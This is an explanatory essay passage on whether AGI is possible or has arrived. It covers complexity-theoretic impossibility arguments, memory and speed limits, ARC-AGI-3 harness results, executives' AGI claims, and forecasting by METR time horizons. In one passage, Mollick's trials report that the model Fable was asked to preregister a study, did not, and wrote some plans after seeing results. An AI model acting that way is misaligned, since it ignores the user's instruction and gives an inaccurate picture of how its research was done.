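Van Rooij and colleagues go further than LeCun and claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is *intractable*: possible in principle, but only with an astronomical amount of time or data. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps takes 10,000, while one that takes 2^*n* steps takes about 10^30.

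"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can collect perfect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and knows that a suitable program exists. The program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and the method doesn't have to succeed every time.

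The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver gets examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must determine whether some small, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The solver is promised that one of the two is true. Computer scientists had already proved this problem intractable, given standard assumptions.

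Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could apply it to the Perfect-vs-Chance examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any of them beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, one almost certainly does not. The solver would then have solved an intractable problem quickly, which is a contradiction, so Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until somebody tests it rigorously.

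Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on examples from any source a fast program could imitate. Human behaviour is much more structured than such sources need to be. For instance, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves. A method could therefore learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, in which case there would be no contradiction.

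Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would work for tasks that machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if photographs and their labels replace situations and behaviour. The proof would then imply that learning to label the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even apply to the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness.

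Van Rooij and colleagues argue that they made Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they may also have made the task much harder by allowing examples from any source. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that no inductive bias makes it easy to learn.

One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including those for secret codes, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. But people have small working memories and would need pen and paper for most such algorithms. Guerzhoy notes that the learning might become easier if the examples included what they wrote down. He claims only that nobody has proved human-like intelligence unlearnable, not that he has shown it can be learned.

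His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like AI. The proof does support the claim that no fast method can learn every rule that a small, fast program could follow, and computer scientists have known results of this kind since the 1980s. This is a more serious problem for Hassabis, because "anything computable" includes all of those rules. A learner with unlimited time could find any of them by trying every small program in turn, but no real machine could try them all, just as no real machine could run AIXItl.

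## Memory and speed in real machines

Hassabis's condition that a system have "enough time and memory" would hardly matter if a machine could always get more of both. People often claim that AGI will have no practical limit on either, because it will run on computers, which don't have to fit in a skull. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a careful version of this claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that computer hardware is "indefinitely scalable up to very high physical limits". AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage.

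The full sentence claims only that memory and speed could go far beyond a human's, although the word "scalable" on its own suggests that they are unlimited. A more modest claim is that a machine's owners can add memory and speed if they pay for them. A machine with unlimited speed could run AIXItl. One with a memory far beyond a human's could keep every document a company had ever produced. If owners have to pay for more memory and speed, what the machine can do depends on the price.

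### What computers have over brains

Bostrom begins his case by comparing the speed of neurons and processors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. The brain makes up for this by using billions of neurons at once, but anything it does in under a second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row.

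Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second at most, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast. If two parts of a mind had to exchange a question and an answer within ten milliseconds, they could be at most 60 centimetres apart in a brain, but 1,500 kilometres apart in a machine that communicated by light. A machine can also be as large as a warehouse. Kaj Sotala, who has written on the advantages of digital minds, points out that their owners can move them to more powerful hardware, whereas people can't drastically upgrade their brains.

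Copying may matter more than any of this, since it spares each new machine the years of schooling that Gubrud mentioned. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that pool what they have learned every hour, though he notes that they would need a common format for their memories. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, adds that a copy can include everything the original has experienced. It also cautions that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough for learning to make good decisions.

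Faster components do not make a whole mind proportionally faster. A large language model needs billions of operations to produce a single token, so running it on a processor ten million times faster than a neuron does not make it think ten million times as fast as a person. Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that the brain still compared well with computers in total processing power. But machines already far exceed people in some respects. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds.

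### Stored files, the context window and lasting learning

Suppose a law firm uses an AI assistant with an archive of millions of documents. Adding more documents costs very little, but a document affects the assistant's answers only while it is in the context window, and reading it there does not change the model. A lawyer who has worked on a hundred cases handles the next one better without rereading the old files, because the experience has changed her. A model would have to change its parameters to learn in this way.

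Machines have their greatest advantage in storage capacity. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult has stored about a billion bits of memories, or 125 megabytes, which is far less than a cheap phone can hold. Describing all the brain's connections would take vastly more. But storage alone is of little value, since nobody would say that a phone remembers more about life than its owner does.

The context window is much more expensive to enlarge. Most language models use a method called attention, which compares each token with every earlier one to work out which of them matter. For a text of *n* tokens, that takes about *n*²/2 comparisons:

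| Length of text | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 500,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 50 million |
| 100,000 tokens (a novel) | 5 billion |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 500 billion |

Ten times as much text therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons, and a model repeats them in each of its many layers. Comparisons are only part of a model's computation, so the total grows less steeply for short texts. Engineers can have the model skip most of the comparisons, but it may then miss an important sentence.

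Beam AI, a software vendor, says the context window of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds 1.05 million tokens, or nearly 800,000 words. If an office worker reads and hears 20,000 words a day, an assistant that kept all of them in a window that size would fill it in about eight working weeks.

Current systems get around this by searching stored files, writing notes for themselves, or using *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary once the window fills up. None of these methods changes the model itself. Lasting learning, on which GPT-5 scored zero, remains a weakness. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning and tasks with very long contexts among the clear practical limitations of today's models.

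### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

Working memory of this kind can greatly change a test score. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the games that come without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

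OpenAI ran that test on its own model and had an interest in a higher score. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found an even larger gap in September. The foundation tested Astra on semi-private games using two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

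| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores on each harness, but they were achieved at different effort settings. When both harnesses use maximum effort, the gap is 36 points.

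On the standard harness, Astra's score mostly rose with the effort it put into reasoning. When it kept its earlier reasoning, the effort setting hardly mattered, probably because a model that remembers how a game works doesn't have to work it out again. Keeping its reasoning also made Astra about 3.7 times as fast on the games it solved both ways, and at maximum effort it cut the cost of the whole test from $26,098 to $17,332. Better memory can therefore meet some of what looks like a need for more speed.

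The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

ARC Prize considers the standard harness the right one for comparing models because it gives every developer's model the same minimal help. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The other harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers kept their train of thought from one move to the next, although they had no scratch pad.

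But neither harness changes the model's internal settings. The 99.9% result is strong evidence that Astra can use what it has learned within a game, but it is no evidence either way about whether Astra could build up experience over a year in a job.

### Limits set by physics

The most general physical limits on computation are far beyond what real machines reach. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated them for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* seconds to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is a very small constant of nature. It can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second. If the laptop could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10^16 joules, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second and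 store about 10^31 bits.

Nobody is likely to build this machine. To use all its memory, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd remarks that the contents would look like a thermonuclear explosion. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a stricter limit of 10^42 operations a second for a one-kilogram computer that performs one operation at a time. Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations a second for ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus.

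Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. If each operation counts as 100,000 elementary steps, even Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is 10^20 times as high.

Some of the ideal machines in the theory of intelligence would exceed even the remote physical limits on memory and speed. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe can hold about 10^90 bits, and that the universe can have performed about 10^120 operations since it began. Block's lookup table would need 10^1,477 entries, and AIXItl would have to run 10^301 programs for each action, so neither would fit within those totals.

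Energy sets a much nearer limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Real chips use far more, because they need a margin for reliability and must charge the wires that carry signals. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. They intend this estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of about ten. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips will reach this estimated limit in the mid-2040s.

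Lloyd explains that only operations that lose information have to release heat, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues leave such reversible machines out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to build them.

Memory accounts for a large part of the energy used in computing. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from an ordinary memory chip takes about 500 times as much energy as doing a calculation with it. A model processing a long conversation has to fetch many numbers for each new token.

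The speed of light already limits how fast real machines can run. Light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle of an H100's clock, so a signal takes more than 1,200 cycles to cross a data centre 200 metres long. Adding chips lets a machine do more things at once, but it can't speed up a long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

### Work that has to wait

Long before AI systems reach these physical limits, they will face tasks that cannot be sped up. A trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however quickly a machine can analyse the results. Genewein and colleagues include "real time" among the basic limits on any superintelligence, because some things, such as living organisms and economies, may be too complex to simulate accurately enough. Building equipment also takes time.

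The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the effect in 1967, for programs that a computer could only partly split among several processors. Amdahl's law applies equally well to projects. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks, of which 30 go on waiting for cells to grow:

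| Speed-up of the other work | Length of project | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 weeks | 1 |
| 10 times | 37 weeks | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 30.7 weeks | 3.26 times |
| Unlimited | 30 weeks | 3.33 times |

A tenfold speed-up saves 63 weeks, and any further speed-up, even to infinite speed, saves at most seven more. The same arithmetic applies when AI systems speed up AI research, if part of that research is waiting for long training runs to finish.

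Copies of the system don't shorten the wait either. A thousand copies could run a thousand projects at once, so more would finish each year, but each would still take at least 30 weeks and need a laboratory.

A clever enough system might need fewer experiments, however. Astra's results on the games in ARC-AGI-3 give some reason to expect this. With its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person who completed the level. If a system could halve the 30 weeks of waiting by choosing better experiments, the greatest possible gain would double to 6.7 times. But the games have fixed goals and, unlike cells, always respond in the same way to the same action.

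People can be a bottleneck too. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, and measured output at each stage from writing code to releasing software. The tools included code completion as the developer typed, agents that worked alongside the developer, and agents that worked alone.

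With all these tools together, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. Agents that work alone cannot publish releases and are left out of the 30% figure, so it is slightly fairer to compare it with the rise in commits without those agents, which was 140%.

If coding became 2.4 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as frequent, a rough estimate from Amdahl's law is that coding was about 40% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.7 times as frequent.

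Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model that holds people's effort at the later stages fixed. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of reviewing it and preparing a release. In one illustration using their estimate, 1% more code would raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, but unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Developers could use some of the time they save to review code, so the real limit is probably higher.

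The study was observational, so some developers may have taken up AI tools just as a busy period began. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if busy periods explained all of that rise, most of AI's effect on coding would remain. More releases do not necessarily mean more value. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months did not.

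This bottleneck may not last. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's view that AI does some of the remaining tasks badly, and that firms still organise work as they did before AI. Better tools and new ways of working could change both. A firm can hand code review to a machine once it trusts the machine enough, but a machine can't take over the five-year wait for a clinical trial.

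### What more hardware can buy

Memory and speed cost money, and the price has been falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If the cost kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But they point out that more advanced systems may need much more computation, which would cancel some of the saving.

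More computation does not always add much ability. Suppose the only way to solve a scheduling problem were to try every combination, and each extra item doubled the number of combinations. A chip that checked 10^15 combinations a second could handle about 75 items in a year. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, with its 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, could handle about 193. Better methods than trying everything usually exist, and good approximate answers often take far less work. Genewein and colleagues attribute most breakthroughs in search to such improvements, since brute force fails at nearly everything beyond toy problems.

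Of the three readings, the claim that AGI will have unlimited memory or speed is false. The claim that it will far exceed people is already true of storage, copying and reading speed, but not yet of lasting learning, and it will not be true of projects that have to wait for events outside the machine. The remaining claim holds generally: owners can buy more memory and speed, with returns that depend on the task. A claim that a machine could do something "given enough time and memory" therefore needs an estimate of how much would be enough and what that would cost.

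## Whether AGI has already arrived

Soon after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two executives said that AGI existed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither specified a definition of AGI or a test for it, as the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, pointed out that month. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia is one of OpenAI's major partners.

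Brockman gave a reason for his claim, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought it particularly important that Astra could operate a person's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. That ability is relevant to any definition of AGI based on office work, but he didn't say how much of that work Astra could do, or how reliably.

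Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's two published definitions of AGI both expose flaws in the claims about Astra. For example, the phrase "generally smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, at which tasks and with which tools. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, but the same problem prevents anyone from showing that Astra falls short of AGI.

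Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched *all* human mental abilities, and expected to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. He may well be right, but most definitions of AGI require less. A system could fail at a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most paid work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

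### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades and found direct evidence for only some of them. The strongest evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

OpenAI's own results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It is hard to judge from such percentages whether a system is AGI without knowing how skilled workers would score. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be impressive if skilled workers scored 30%, but poor if they scored 95%.

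The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Other proposed tests would need a robot, including Wozniak's coffee test and the Robot Student Test, in which a machine would enrol at a university and earn a degree. Astra is software, so it could attempt these only if someone else supplied a body.

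The Society also warned against crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the executives' claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. Having one system that discovers proofs and another that runs an office does not show that either is general.

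### The Riemann hypothesis and a claim of superintelligence

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

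Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the maintainers of Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis. Separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so the code had not proved an easier claim by mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean's checker has several versions in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

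The proof therefore looks correct, although no human fully understands it yet. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize. The institute's rules, written before anyone expected AI to contribute, require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

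On 22 November, Elon Musk posted that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista (2026) reports that he was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis and did not say which model he meant. I. J. Good described a superintelligent machine as one that would far surpass every person at *all* intellectual activities, and a proof is evidence about only one of them. Claude also had expert help from Alpöge, who steered the project towards a promising approach, though he says that Claude often "outpaced" him and made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

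People often imagine AI progressing from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's alternative, "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. If Claude is a savant, it could solve problems that no mathematician had been able to solve for 167 years, and do so before any system matched an ordinary office worker in every area.

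Yann LeCun answered Musk by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots still can't do what an untrained eight-year-old can. This is a strong reply to a claim of superintelligence in Good's sense, but a weaker one to claims of AGI, because many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. The 20-hour figure is also too low on Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning, because a fair comparison would count the relevant experience of the previous 17 years, when the learner watched traffic, judged distances and rode in cars.

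### The argument that AGI came before Astra

Some scholars had already concluded that AGI existed seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, begin from an informal definition of general intelligence: the ability to do almost all the mental tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

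1. Individual people have general intelligence, although no person is perfect or has mastered every subject. A machine therefore needs neither perfection nor mastery of everything.
2. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
3. Current language models hold conversations, win gold medals at olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. This is more evidence than people usually demand of one another.
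4. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

The third step relies on three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert performance across several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the first two and the third is too much to require, since hardly any human reaches it. For the first tier, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human.

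Chen and colleagues also argue that common objections don't rule out general intelligence in language models. The models don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which people consulted for answers. They have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn can play as well as one who took a single year.

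The chess comparison is the least convincing of these. It shows that a slow learner can become just as skilled, but Chollet and others would say that skill is different from intelligence. A system that needs ten times as many examples will also fall behind whenever the work changes.

The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out a different problem in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but they call it biased towards humans when critics bring up the ability to control a body. They could avoid the inconsistency by limiting their definition to tasks that don't involve movement, as Morris and colleagues do.

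Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reject the second step, arguing that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly. Similarly, language models often agreed with human judges about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin, the people tended to withhold a firm judgement, while the models gave a confident one.

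Both examples show that a single test is not enough. Behaviour may still be the right kind of evidence, since further behaviour exposed the differences. A second task, for instance, would soon reveal the pigeon's limits.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, makes a stronger objection with a version of Ned Block's lookup table, which would give good answers without any intelligence. He therefore thinks that how a machine came about is relevant evidence. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin said that no level of performance alone would persuade him that a machine was intelligent.

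Maudlin's objection matters to anyone who wants to know whether a machine has a mind like ours, but much less to a government worried about jobs, since a machine that only imitates a mind would have the same effect on employment if it did the same work.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. Henry Molaison, who could form no new memories of events, had general intelligence by any ordinary standard but couldn't have held most jobs. A language model with a similar gap might also be generally intelligent without being AGI, which usually means matching people across most mental tasks. Chen and colleagues have a good case that language models are generally intelligent in the sense that Molaison was, but they have not shown that the models could replace both him and the people who looked after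 his affairs.

### "Jagged AGI"

By November 2026 the best models could complete projects that would take a person months, so gaps in their ability were harder to find. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, looked for them in Claude Fable 5.2, a new Anthropic model, before its public launch. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this excludes most jobs, which involve other people and the physical world. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, or what he calls *jagged AGI*, meaning a system that matches experts at many tasks but falls well short at others, including parts of the same project.

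In one trial, Mollick asked Fable for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. To write the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had produced it. But he stopped before launching the business, so he did not learn whether Fable could run one.

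In another trial, Fable chose its own research question and found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%. The design was clever, and Mollick rated the work above what he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister the study, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

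Fable's weakness in these projects was mostly judgement. When Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course taught by W. H. Auden, the first version was accurate but joyless. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but found none of them itself. Needing an editor doesn't disqualify a human expert, so whether this rules out AGI depends on how much supervision the definition allows. The trials are also one user's impressions, with no human experts given the same tasks, and Mollick admits that he could not always tell whether the model had failed or the instruction had been vague.

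### One system, several verdicts

Applied to GPT-6 Astra, the definitions in earlier sections give very different answers:

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | No | It has no body |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | No | It would have to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | The published scores cover only some kinds of computer work |
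| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Not shown | It would have to equal the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, and comparisons with people are scarce |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably not | Full marks require lasting memory, and Astra's internal settings don't change as it works |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Partly | It learned new games in few actions, but how much its training had prepared it is unclear |
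| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | The measure has no pass mark, and nobody can compute it |
| General intelligence (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | They thought that earlier, weaker models already qualified |

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that a vague definition of AGI matters more as AGI gets closer. Someone who predicted in 2000 that AGI would arrive around 2060 had little reason to care whether it had to be able to make coffee, because that might have shifted the date by only five or ten years. In 2026 the same detail can decide whether AGI is already here. This has practical consequences when a contract, law or forecast uses the term. Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI, for example, reportedly depends on AGI. A hospital choosing software can ignore the label and test the system on the tasks it needs done.

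### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI is here often accuse sceptics such as Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts, or raising the standard each time a machine meets it. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that in 2020 Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 solved most of them within two years. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 failed, and a year later GPT-4 could solve most of those too.

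Posing new problems is fair in itself. If AGI means being able to handle unfamiliar problems, testers have to keep inventing them, because developers can train a model on the old ones. But Marcus also took the failures on the first list as a clear sign that researchers should consider other approaches, and the later successes count against that conclusion.

Marcus and his co-authors make the opposite charge, that others have lowered the standard for AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and some people later redefined it in terms of benchmark scores or economic value. This account doesn't fully fit the history, because Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about the work a machine could do.

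Some recent claims, however, use a much lower standard. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announces the first of four stages of AGI, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. Most researchers would call a system confined to one domain narrow AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI was here, as *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) recounts. GPT-4, the best-known model of that year, later scored 27 out of 100 on the ten abilities.

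Standards for intelligence can also shift for reasons unrelated to AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova says that people considered knowing many facts a hallmark of intelligence until encyclopedias and the internet made facts easy to find.

One way to stop both sides from moving the goalposts is to write the standard down and bet on it. Marcus did this with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

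1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and explain the characters' motives.
2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions about it.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
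7. Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, again with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for those odds to be fair. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance.

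A system that did all seven other tasks would still have to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery to reach eight. Very few people could do that, so the bet sets a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. The standard is lower in one respect, because none of the tasks requires a system to remember what it learned last month.

The wording is fixed but still open to argument, which a panel of judges will have to settle. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence for the tenth task, but that task covers arbitrary proofs, and this is only one. The Riemann proof might count as a discovery of the required quality, but the judges would have to decide whether Alpöge's guidance was "little" human help. The terms also refer to AI systems in the plural, so the judges may have to decide whether one system must do all eight tasks.

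## Forecasting from trends and models

Marcus and Brundage's bet specifies the tasks and the deadline, but it gives no reason to expect AI to manage those tasks by the end of 2027 rather than 2035. Other forecasters measure how fast AI is improving, choose a level that matters, and calculate when the trend will reach it. The arithmetic is simple, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from its inputs.

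### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating each model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it, regardless of how long the model takes. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so it had an even chance of completing a task that takes a software engineer four minutes.

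Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores each answer. Engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times, so it used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times on its own, and METR fits a curve to the results:

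ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero. If a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7, the curve gives it an 80% chance at 15-minute tasks and a 20% chance at four-hour tasks.

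The curve is based on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models without this assumption and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so horizon growth in those years may overstate how fast the models were improving. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

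### From twelve hours to a working year

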